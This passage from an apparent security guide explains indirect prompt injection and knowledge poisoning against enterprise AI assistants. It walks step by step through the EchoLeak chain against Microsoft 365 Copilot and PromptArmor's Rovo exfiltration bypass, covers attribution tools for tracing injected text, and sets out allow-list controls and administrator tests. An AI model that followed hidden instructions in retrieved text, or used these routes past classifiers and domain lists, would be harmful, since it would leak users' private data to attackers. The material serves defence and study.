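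In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that a model's attention spreads across several texts when each could produce the answer. Their method scores the texts in random subsets, which separates most duplicates, and averages the results. They compared it with older methods, including *TracLLM* (2025), which searches a long context in stages. In one test, they planted five false texts for each question in a collection from which the system retrieved 50 texts. In the other, they inserted the same hostile instruction five times into a long document. Each method selected the five texts it scored as most responsible for the answer, and the percentages show what share of those were planted.

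| Method | False texts: correct | Seconds per answer | Hostile instruction: correct | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own citations | 74% | 0.9 | 22% | 2.2 |
| Removing one text at a time | 24% | 32.5 | 17% | 192.1 |
| Testing each text alone | 87% | 1.8 | 94% | 4.2 |
| Shapley values | 82% | 152.2 | 68% | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 179.5 | 72% | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 | 94% | 403.7 |
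| AT2 | 66% | 1.7 | 87% | 2.6 |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 8.5 | 99% | 21.7 |

Removing one text at a time does badly because, as in the payment example, the other planted texts keep the answer in place. Testing each text alone is fast and does well here, but it can miss texts that affect the answer only in combination. The model's own citations are least reliable when someone has planted instructions, and an attacker can also plant instructions about what to cite. AttnTrace's developers ran this comparison on the small Llama-3.1-8B model, so the ranking may differ in other tests.

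*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed in another way. It scores each source's support for each key point of an answer only once, then calculates exact Shapley values from those scores. It is designed to share credit fairly among source providers. It is less suitable for an investigation, because a source can support a point without having influenced the model.

### Investigating a suspected injection

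Suppose the assistant tells the employee to send a supplier's bank details to an unfamiliar address, and the security team suspects that a retrieved email contained an instruction for the model. The team can use attribution to decide which passage to read first. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests of ContextCite, the injected text ranked first more than 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues had a model review an 18,350-word online research paper that already contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and AttnTrace found the instruction in 36 seconds.

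A team without access to a commercial model's internals can use an open model to trace the commercial model's answers. Wang and colleagues traced answers from GPT-5 by running AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B, and found 92% of the texts that carried planted instructions. Removing the five texts identified for each answer reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. The open model may respond to different text from the original model, so the team should remove the suspect passage and run the original model again. If the harmful advice disappears, that is stronger evidence than AttnTrace's score that the passage caused it.

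A high score does not show that a passage is hostile, because a correct policy also scores highly when the model relies on it, and some passage comes first in every ranking. The team also needs the complete retrieval record to find out who wrote the email, whether the permission check and the allow-list should have admitted it, and whether an instruction in one document led the assistant to open another.

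Attribution can also miss indirect effects within an answer. Suppose the assistant writes, "The terms are 60 days. An invoice dated 1 June is due on 31 July." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the wiki page while keeping the first sentence may barely change the second sentence's probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of ContextCite. The investigator should also test the first sentence.

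### How much restriction helps when the model can use its training

Restricting retrieval limits which documents reach the model, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Suppose the assistant can search only the policy library and answers "30 days" with a citation to the current policy. Many policies use 30 days, so the model may also have learned that answer in training. If removing the policy lowers the answer's probability only from 95% to 60%, the model would probably have given the same answer without it.

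This hardly matters to the purchasing employee, because the answer agrees with a policy whose owner, version and approval the company can show, and that is enough to justify using it. The model's reliance on training becomes a problem when the finance director changes the term to 45 days and the assistant still answers "30 days", perhaps citing the new policy.

The company can test for this in advance. Wallat and colleagues reason that when the relevant information in a faithfully cited document is altered, the model should change its answer or draw on something else. In a test copy of the library, the company could replace 30 with 37, an unusual term the model is unlikely to produce from training. If the answer changes to 37, it depends on the passage, but if it stays at 30 with the same citation, the citation is misleading.

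*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a similar test of legal reasoning in seven open models. Across the tests, the models named the correct legal authority in 67% to 100% of outputs. On two sets of court cases, however, changing the authority in the question changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time. Some unchanged verdicts may be right, because two legal rules can lead to the same result. A payment term doesn't have that ambiguity, so the company's test would be easier to interpret.

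Restricting retrieval helps most when an answer is wrong. With all four sources open, an incorrect "60 days" could have come from the wiki, an email, a web page or training. If the context contains only the current 30-day policy, the auditor can rule out the documents and look for a fault in the model. Restriction also helps more with facts that exist only in company records, such as a negotiated 37-day term, because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training. For common knowledge, such as the usual length of payment terms, even a correct citation to an approved source is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

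## How can retrieved text take control of an AI assistant?

Suppose the supplier's email about 14-day terms also contains white text on a white background, with an instruction that any summary of the message should tell the reader to update the supplier's bank details. The employee never sees this text, but the indexing software extracts the words without their colour, and the assistant later places them in the context beside the employee's question. If the model follows the instruction, someone with no access to the company's systems has changed what the assistant tells the company's employees.

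Retrieved text can take control of an AI assistant through indirect prompt injection. The attack is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the assistant and relies on it to fetch the text.

### Why a model can follow instructions in a document

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens and predicts each token of its answer from all the tokens before it. Developers put markers between the instructions, the question and the retrieved chunks, and train models to give the company's instructions priority. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the priority is only a tendency learned in training, which nothing in the model enforces.

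The company can't make the model ignore the retrieved chunks, because an assistant that answers from documents has to let them change its output. The policy's "30 days" should change the answer. The policy may also contain a sentence the assistant should pass on, such as "Refer any supplier who wants faster payment to the finance team". A hostile sentence in an email can have exactly the same form. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote each one and what the company wants, and neither can be determined from the words alone.

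In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with a much older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine never interprets anything the visitor types as an instruction.

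Language models cannot strictly separate instructions from data, because they process both in the same way, by predicting the next token. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way developers can fix SQL injection. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking which text is data, can only make an attack less likely to succeed.

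The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. The supplier can't open the policy library or the employee's other emails, but the assistant can, and it reads the supplier's text.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the attack. Until then, research had assumed that the person typing the prompt was the attacker. They set out several ways to deliver hostile text:

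| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The attacker publishes text and waits for a search to find it | A web page about supplier payment terms |
| Active | The attacker sends text to a system that the assistant reads | An email to the purchasing employee |
| User-driven | The attacker tricks a person into pasting the text | A question copied from a website |
| Hidden | The attacker disguises the text, or plants a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one | Words inside an image in a supplier's brochure |

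Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text on that page influenced the model even when the user could not see the text. They also observed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out what to say or search for to reach it. They said such attacks could lead to data theft, fraud, false summaries and messages that spread from one assistant to another through email.

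### Four stages

An attack has to pass through four stages. The attacker must place the text somewhere the assistant searches, the search must return it, the model must follow it, and the result must do some damage. The chance of harm is the product of the four, each calculated on the condition that the earlier stages succeeded:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{obeyed}) \times P(\text{effect})$$

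In a large company, even low rates can lead to frequent incidents. If 5,000 staff each ask ten questions a day, and one question in 1,000 brings a hostile chunk into the context, the model receives 50 hostile chunks a day. If it follows the instructions in 1% of them, the assistant carries out a hostile instruction about once every two days.

Whether an attacker can place instructions in a source depends on who can write to it. An attacker has to get past 12 editors to use the policy library, but needs only an email address to use the mailbox. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. About a fifth of the instructions it found came from someone other than the site's operator, in text such as job adverts and comments.

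### Will the search return the hostile text?

Many early demonstrations skipped the retrieval stage, for example by putting the hostile text in the latest email and having the user ask about the latest email. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this stage with ordinary questions on 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one hostile passage and checked whether it appeared among the five best matches.

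A plain hostile passage never took control of the assistant with any collection tested. Vector search ranks such a passage low because an instruction to disregard other information has little in common with a question about, for example, payment terms.

Chang and colleagues then divided the hostile passage into two parts. One carries the instruction. The other is a short string of words that only moves the passage's vector close to the question's vector and needn't make sense to a reader. With a string of 5 to 10 tokens, the search returned the passage for nearly every question on seven of the collections. On two harder collections, it usually took about 15 tokens for the search to return the passage for more than 80% of questions.

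They also tried eight open and commercial embedding models on a collection of financial questions and reported near-perfect retrieval for all of them. Larger and newer models were no safer. Preparing the text for one question cost between $0.21 and $0.76 with the commercial models.

The attacker has to tailor the text to a particular question, though rewording that question before the search reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most collections. The attacker also needs access to the company's embedding model or a good guess at which one it uses. Text prepared with one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while text prepared with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

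Genuine documents that closely match the question provide some protection, because the hostile passage has to outrank them. In the collection of web passages where the attack sometimes failed, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A company whose approved sources cover a topic thoroughly is therefore harder to attack on that topic than one whose search returns weak matches.

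These results apply only to vector search. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine it with keyword search or use another model to reorder the results, and they acknowledge that either might make the attack less successful.

### Will the model obey?

Measured rates of obedience range from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the hostile text.

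Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found on real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials.

| Models | Followed the hostile instruction | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Small open | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open | 1.2% | 13.8% |
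| Commercial | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Pointing out an instruction didn't always prevent obedience. In six trials, a model recognised the hostile text and followed it anyway.

Models also obeyed a page's instructions more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of the time) than as HTML (1.1%). Part of this difference is misleading, because the HTML was so long that a fifth of those trials ended in errors. But HTML can show that a passage is hidden or sits in a comment. This is a concern for company indexes, because software that reduces emails and web pages to plain text before storing them discards those clues.

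Chang and colleagues found much higher success rates when they wrote the hostile text themselves. In their tests on 11 open models, a single retrieved passage telling the model to answer "Yes" to every question often worked close to 100% of the time. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than the base versions, and larger models were no less vulnerable than smaller ones.

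The two studies measure different threats. Most instructions on the web are crude and not written for a particular system, so the low rates reflect what an assistant is likely to encounter by chance. An attacker who has studied the assistant can expect to succeed more often.

### What can the attacker achieve?

The damage depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes answers can mislead the employee, while one that sends emails or runs programs can act without the employee's involvement. David C advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

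Chang and colleagues tested this with real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They wrote ten questions that a mailbox owner might often ask and added one hostile email to the collection for each. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model from 2024. In the version of the attack shown here, the search returned the hostile email at least 98% of the time, so the differences come almost entirely from the later stages.

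| What the hostile email sought | Assistant's design | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer to the question | Single agent | 16% |
| An outgoing email with a fraudulent link | Single agent | 84% |
| An email with a fraudulent link to every contact | Single agent | 98% |
| A program that copies the user's SSH keys to the attacker | Single agent | 2% |
| A program that copies the user's SSH keys to the attacker | Several agents | 80% |

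A single agent almost never ran the program for stealing SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to other computers. Chang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's caution about openly harmful text. That caution did little to prevent it from emailing every contact, which looks like routine office work.

The keys were much less safe when several agents shared the task, with one reading the emails and another running code. The researchers suggest that the second agent treated the program as harmless because it came from another agent, and that the second agent never saw the hostile email or the user's question. A model that resists an attack when it sees the whole task may therefore fail to resist it when it sees only part.

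### EchoLeak: one email against Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats. The flaw, known as EchoLeak and catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, let an outsider steal data by sending one email. The victim didn't have to click on anything and only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question later. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack passed one boundary after another:

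1. **Access to the assistant.** Only employees could use Copilot. But Copilot searched their mailboxes, and anyone could send an email to those.
2. **The injection detector.** Microsoft used a classifier to catch hostile instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
3. **Relevance.** The email was long and presented itself as a guide to many workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave, with the hostile instructions under each. Once the software had split it into chunks, one of them was likely to match whatever the employee asked.
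4. **The line between outside and inside text.** The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. The context could include internal files and earlier messages, which the sender had no right to read.
5. **Link removal.** Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers. The filter missed an alternative notation for the same kind of link.
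6. **The need for a click.** A link sends data only if someone clicks on it, so the researchers made the model produce an image instead. Browsers fetch images automatically, and the request for this image would carry the stolen data in its address.
7. **The list of permitted domains.** Copilot's page told the browser to load images only from certain domains, most of them Microsoft's, which blocked the attacker's own server. But one permitted domain belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams passed it on to the attacker.
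8. **The citation.** The email also told its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite the email.

The seventh boundary was itself an allow-list, and it worked as Microsoft had configured it. It failed because approving a domain also approved every service on it, including one that could forward data elsewhere. Aim Labs had already found a similar route through SharePoint, another permitted Microsoft service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. A company that approves a domain therefore needs to know both who owns it and what its services can do.

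Aim Labs calls the fourth failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted sender directs the model to data the sender is not allowed to see. Ravia considers it the core of the attack. The permission check described earlier would not have caught it, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the files.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date Microsoft's full repair to May 2025. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both sides published the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from outside content. They also mention reports of a new option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. That option would stop the attack at retrieval, but the purchasing employee could then no longer ask Copilot what a supplier had written.

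Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, saw EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already found in a dozen products. Each product combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The theft fails if any one of these is missing, so a company can ask which of them a given assistant could do without.

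### Planting false facts instead of instructions

Knowledge poisoning plants false information in a source the assistant retrieves, and it works without giving the model any instructions. For example, if someone edits the staff wiki to say, falsely, that payment terms for new suppliers are 10 days, the assistant may repeat the error while doing what the company asked, which is to answer from the supplied text.

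| | Indirect prompt injection | Knowledge poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | An instruction to the model | A false statement |
| The model's error | It follows text that it should only have read | None, given the text it received |
| Direct damage | Anything the assistant can do | A wrong answer |
| Clues for a detector | Wording that gives orders | Often none, because the text looks like any other document |

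The best-known demonstration is *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024. They built each false passage from two parts. The first part got the passage retrieved, in the simplest version by repeating the expected question word for word. The second part stated the false answer in convincing prose. When they added five such passages per question to collections of millions of texts, the models gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

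Chang and colleagues repeated the attack with a single false passage per question. It succeeded 58% of the time when the passage began with the whole question. Their own method replaced the question with two tokens and succeeded just as often, or 50% of the time with one token. An editor who looks for copied questions at the top of a page would miss this newer version. They tested Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But even a better model can't tell from the text alone that the finance team never agreed to 10 days.

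Poisoning is normally traceable because the false answer cites the page that contains it, and the page's history shows who made the edit. But an attacker who injects instructions can include one to leave out the citation, as in the EchoLeak email.

### Attacks in real use in 2026

The web contains many instructions aimed at AI systems, but few of them try to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 such instructions on 9,676 pages in a sample of the web from October 2025, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387. Some instructions had more than one goal, so the figures below add up to more than this total.

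| Apparent goal | Instructions found |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these instructions come from website owners who want to keep AI systems away from their content. About 87% were invisible to human visitors. The search looked for known phrases, so it missed disguised instructions and most of those in other languages. It also missed pages that show hostile text only to AI agents. The true number is therefore higher, and the instructions it missed may well include the more skilful attacks.

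Google reached a similar conclusion from its own scans. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a small number of attempts at data theft, most of them simple. It did not see significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. But the instructions it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

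Reports from later in the year describe clearer criminal intent. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. The same month, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) described criminal forums that advertised injection tools from about $150 a month.

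The October report *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) is closest to the purchasing employee's situation. It covers research by the security company Barracuda on emails that target both the reader and the reader's assistant. In one example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false urgent task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, which would lead the employee to send money to the attacker.

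All of these are attempts, and they don't show how often attackers succeed. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and mentions no company that lost money. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. These demonstrations show that recent products remain vulnerable, but they aren't evidence of losses to criminals.

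Confirmed harm is harder to count than attempts because a successful attack may look like something else. If the employee changes a supplier's bank details after reading a false summary, it looks like ordinary invoice fraud in the accounts. Only a retrieval record that includes the final context would show that the request came from hidden text in an email.

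## How is a list of approved sources enforced?

An allow-list only works where software checks it. The purchasing employee's assistant can get text in several ways, and a check on one does not cover the others.

| Where the list acts | What it keeps out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Documents from unapproved sources | Live connectors and web search, which do not use the index |
| Search | Chunks labelled with an unapproved source | Wrongly labelled chunks, and pages the assistant opens without searching |
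| Opening a page | Addresses outside the list | Text in search results, which reaches the model before it opens anything |
| Adding a connector | Connectors the company has not approved | Whatever an approved connector goes on to read |
| Network | Connections from company devices to unlisted hosts | Searches and fetches that run on a provider's servers |

Indexing is the most reliable point at which to enforce the list for stored documents. If the staff wiki never enters the index, the assistant can't retrieve it from there for any question, even a harmless one about parking. A filter during search is more flexible because it can vary with the question or cover only some sites, as Microsoft's Restricted SharePoint Search does.

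Network lists do not restrict every way an assistant can retrieve information. In Claude Desktop, Anthropic lets an administrator list the hosts that the assistant may contact when it fetches a page or runs a typed command. Web search, connectors and the app's own connections do not use that list. Cassidy, which makes another workplace assistant, warns that its network controls apply to code the assistant runs, but not to web search, page fetching or connectors.

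The same list can work differently within one product. In Claude Desktop's Chat and Cowork modes, the app blocks fetches from unlisted hosts. In Code sessions, listing a host only pre-approves it, and Anthropic states that the list does not block fetches from other hosts. New Code sessions also start in a mode that doesn't ask the user before fetching from an unlisted host. An administrator who wants a person to approve each of these fetches must change a separate setting.

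### Filtering before or after ranking

Search software can apply the list before ranking, so that only approved chunks compete, or afterwards, by deleting unapproved chunks from the results. Suppose the company approves only the policy library for the supplier question and the software keeps three chunks. Without a filter, the ranking is:

| Rank | Chunk | Score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wiki page: 60 days | 0.95 | No |
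| 2 | Onboarding guide on the wiki: 60 days | 0.93 | No |
| 3 | Policy: 30 days | 0.89 | Yes |
| 4 | Supplier's email: 14 days | 0.76 | No |
| 5 | Policy: deposits on custom orders are due at once | 0.71 | Yes |
| 6 | Policy: only the finance director may agree other terms | 0.68 | Yes |

Filtering after ranking removes two of the top three results, so the model receives the 30-day rule without the exception for deposits. Filtering before ranking gives the model all three policy chunks. If one more wiki page outranked the policy, filtering after ranking would leave no results, and the assistant would wrongly report that the library has no payment terms. Any employee could cause this by writing a few wiki pages on the subject, even though the model would never read them.

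Developers can compensate by retrieving more candidates before they filter. But if only 2% of closely matching chunks come from approved sources, the top 50 contain just one approved chunk on average. Treating the chunks as independent, the chance that they contain none is:

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Filtering before the search avoids the problem, but a filter that excludes most of the index can slow the search or make it miss good matches, because vector databases usually find close matches by a shortcut instead of comparing every vector. A second check just before chunks enter the context is still worthwhile, because it can catch a source whose approval the company withdrew after indexing.

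### How a list entry matches an address

For web sources, a list entry is usually a domain name, and products differ on what a name covers. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, developers who use the company's search and fetch tools can include a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones in each request, but not both.

| Entry | What it matches in web search | What it matches in web fetch |
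|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | The site and all its subdomains | The site and all its subdomains |
| `docs.example.com` | That subdomain only | That subdomain only |
| `example.com/blog` | Pages under that path | Nothing |
| `example.com/*/articles` | Pages that fit the pattern | Nothing |
| `*.example.com` | Invalid, so the request fails | Invalid, so the request fails |

The path rule is dangerous in a deny-list, where an entry such as `example.com/blog` removes the blog from search results but doesn't stop the fetch tool from opening it. In an allow-list, the same entry is safe but inconvenient, because it doesn't let the fetch tool open the blog.

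Claude Desktop's network list, by contrast, accepts `*.example.com`, which matches every subdomain but not `example.com` itself, so an administrator who wants both must list both. Claude's browser extension has its own site list. A company that uses all of these products has to maintain several lists and keep them consistent.

Other providers' tools may have no equivalent setting. Posit's *tool_web_fetch*, a reference page for a library that works with several companies' models, marks domain lists for page fetching as supported only by Claude. Where administrators configure search can also depend on who runs the model. When a company uses Claude Desktop through Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, search runs inside the model call, and Anthropic directs administrators to the cloud provider for any setup. With Amazon Bedrock, the company instead adds a search service to the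 app.

Lookalike characters are another problem. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives the example of a domain that looks like `amazon.com` but is different because its first letter is a Cyrillic "а". The main danger is that an administrator pastes the false name from an email into the allow-list and approves a stranger's site. Anthropic recommends using only ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation) where possible. The internet's naming system stores names with other letters in an ASCII form that begins with `xn--`, so keeping the list in that form makes the substitution visible.

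### Combining a company's list with a request's list

A company may want one list for everyone and a shorter list for each assistant. The shorter list should be able to narrow the company's list but never widen it. A domain is then permitted only if both lists cover it:

$$\text{permitted} = \text{organisation's list} \cap \text{request's list}$$

Suppose the purchasing assistant sends its own list with each web search, and a plain domain covers its subdomains:

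| Organisation's list | Request's list | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| `gov.example` | `tax.gov.example` | `tax.gov.example` |
| `guides.trade-magazine.example` | `trade-magazine.example` | `guides.trade-magazine.example` |
| `standards.example` | No entry | Nothing |
| No entry | `supplier-forum.example` | Nothing |

In the first two rows, the narrower entry applies. A program that only matched identical entries would find none and produce an empty list. A search tool that treats an empty list as "allow nothing" would then block every search, which is a nuisance, but one that treats it as "no restriction" would let the assistant search the whole web.

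Products treat a missing list and an empty one differently. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a missing list means Anthropic's default list applies and an empty one blocks everything. Anthropic also warns that a long domain list can make a search request too large to run.

Claude Desktop applies the narrowing rule to individual users, who can make search or fetching stricter than their company's configuration but not looser.

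### Redirects and shared hosts

A website can redirect a request to another address, often harmlessly, as when an old page has been replaced. But if the software checks only the first address, an approved site that redirects requests anywhere lets it reach sites that aren't on the list. In Chat and Cowork, Claude Desktop checks each redirect target against the list before sending the next request. According to Anthropic, the app's list no longer applies if the company routes fetches through its own server, which then decides which hosts and redirect targets to reach.

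Approving a domain also approves everyone who can publish on it. If a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, approving `hosting.example` lets in every customer, including new ones, while approving `partner.hosting.example` lets in only the partner. If the host gives customers paths instead, such as `hosting.example/partner`, an entry with a path works for Anthropic's search tool but not for its fetch tool. The enterprise must then either approve the whole host for fetching or not fetch from it.

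Comments and forums create the same problem on a site with a reputable owner. If the trade magazine keeps its forum on a separate subdomain, the company can approve only the subdomain that holds the articles, but a domain rule can't separate an article from readers' comments on the same page.

### Reading from a domain and sending data to it

Permission to read from a domain always includes some ability to send data to it, because a request can carry private data in the page's address.

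How much data can leave depends on the tool. In Chat and Cowork, the model can give Claude Desktop's fetch tool only an address, with no attached data or login details. Anthropic limits addresses in the developers' version to 250 characters. If 50 of those identify the site and page, 200 remain for data, so five fetches could carry 1,000 characters, which is enough for a supplier's bank details but not for a long contract. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of fetches, so a developer has to choose one.

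An assistant's commands can send much more data than a page fetch can. In Claude Desktop, adding a host to the list for page fetching also lets the assistant's commands reach it. Anthropic warns that if many organisations share a listed host, such as a cloud provider's service, a command can send data to an account outside the company. Suppose an administrator lists a cloud storage host so that the assistant can read a public price list there. A command could then send the company's files to anyone with an account on that host.

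It is safer to keep one list of sites the assistant may read and another of services and accounts it may send data to, preferably with a person's approval. The first list still needs care because a site on it may forward what it receives, as a Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak.

A system can also stop the model from opening addresses it has written itself. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, a result from the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch result.

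Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, considers the ban on model-written addresses the most protective part of this rule, but finds the rest too loose. Many applications paste untrusted text, such as an email, into what the software treats as the user's message. The tool would then accept an address from the supplier's email as if the employee had typed it. The attacker wrote that address in advance, so it can't contain the company's secrets, but fetching it can bring more hostile text into the context.

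Some data can still leave through the model's choice of link. If a hostile page offers 100 numbered links and instructions to open the one that matches the company's payment term, a request for link 30 reveals the term. A choice among *N* links reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, or about 6.6 bits for 100 links. This method leaks data far more slowly than putting a document into an address, but it can still reveal a price or a short code. A domain list prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't control an approved page. Willison considers such a list the much stronger mechanism, but says it is tricky to find domains that nobody can use to carry data out.

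### Allow-lists for connectors

Connectors need their own approved list because one new connector can bring in a whole mailbox or database. Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside programs, called MCP servers, that provide tools. By default, anyone using Claude Code can connect any MCP server. Anthropic reviews connectors before adding them to its public directory, but it does not audit their security.

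An administrator can identify an approved server in three ways:

- **By name.** This is only a label that the user chooses. Anyone can call any server "github", so Anthropic says a name entry is not a security control.
- **By command.** For a server on the user's own computer, the command that starts it must match exactly, including every option. The check ignores environment variables, some of which can change what the program loads.
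- **By address.** For a remote server, the address must match a pattern. A blocking pattern of `https://staging.example.com/*` covers only the standard port (a numbered entry point on a host), so the same server on port 8443 gets past it.

Claude Code combines the allow-lists and deny-lists from all its settings, including the user's own. It checks the deny-list first, and an allow-list entry can't override a match there. Users can add to the company's allow-list unless the administrator turns on a setting that makes only the company's allow-list count. For tighter control, the administrator can install a file with a fixed set of servers, which stops users from adding others.

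None of these checks covers what an approved server reads. The server's owner can connect it to a new source without changing its address. Personal accounts are another gap. In *Restrict Rovo to connect 3rd party app like Personal Google Drive*, Bangnimnoy (2026) asked Atlassian's user forum how to stop staff from linking their own Google Drive accounts to Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. Another user replied in June that administrators could manage their company's data sources but had no global control for blocking personal accounts.

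### The Atlassian Rovo case

Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, a company wiki. When Atlassian announced web search for Rovo's agents in early 2026, it told customers that if an administrator had disabled the feature, "Agents will stay strictly internal." In August, the security company PromptArmor showed that agents did not stay strictly internal even when web search was disabled.

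PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a document called "Backlog Guide", containing hidden instructions, and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence as requested. It then followed the hidden instructions, added what it had found to the address of an attacker's website and opened that address. The tickets and documents appeared in the website's log.

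The attack still worked with web search switched off for the whole organisation. That setting removed Rovo's ability to search the web but not its separate tool for opening search results, which could open an address the model had just written. Rovo also didn't ask the user to approve the request, and someone who reopened the chat later saw only the suggested ticket changes.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News (2026) disputes the label because the victim has to give Rovo the hostile document and make a request. PromptArmor says the hostile instructions could also be in other places, including support tickets and connectors. An allow-list for web pages would not have blocked a document the employee uploaded, but a limit on where Rovo could send requests would have stopped the theft.

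PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August. By 8 August, The Hacker News had found no confirmation of a fix, and no other researcher had publicly reproduced the bypass. Neither PromptArmor nor the finder of a second Rovo flaw reported that anyone had used these attacks against a real organisation.

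Atlassian repaired that second flaw on 8 July. In *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a researcher called loacker showed that a link could load an attacker's instructions directly into a victim's Rovo chat. Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward. Neither side has said whether the repair affected the route PromptArmor used.

By December 2026, Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* described two switches, both on by default. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public pages, and "Web search", which requires web access, controls whether it can search for them. The first switch addresses the gap that PromptArmor found, though Atlassian's page doesn't mention the flaw. The page also warns that a connected tool may still work when web access is off, so an administrator should turn off both switches and test the result.

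To block Rovo entirely on a site with several Jira products, an administrator has to block it for each one, because Rovo's chat and search remain available as long as any Jira product on the site still has Rovo.

### Tests for an administrator

Data could still leave through the URL-opening tool when the Rovo administrator's switch was off, and only a test of that tool would have shown this. A company can run such tests with harmless pages on domains it owns and check its server logs for requests.

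| Test | Result if the restriction works |
|---|---|
| Switch off web access, then ask the assistant to open a test page with a random code in its address | The server log shows no request with that code |
| Ask for an unlisted page through each available tool: fetch, typed command, browser and connector | No request arrives by any route |
| Approve a test page that redirects to an unlisted domain | The second domain receives no request |
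| Request a subdomain, a blocked path and an unusual port | Each result agrees with the product's matching rules |
| Send a request list with an unapproved domain, then an empty list | The assistant never gains access to more than the company's list |
| Add an unapproved MCP server under an approved name, and link a personal drive | The software refuses both |
| Ask a question that many unapproved chunks match closely | The retrieval record still contains enough approved chunks |

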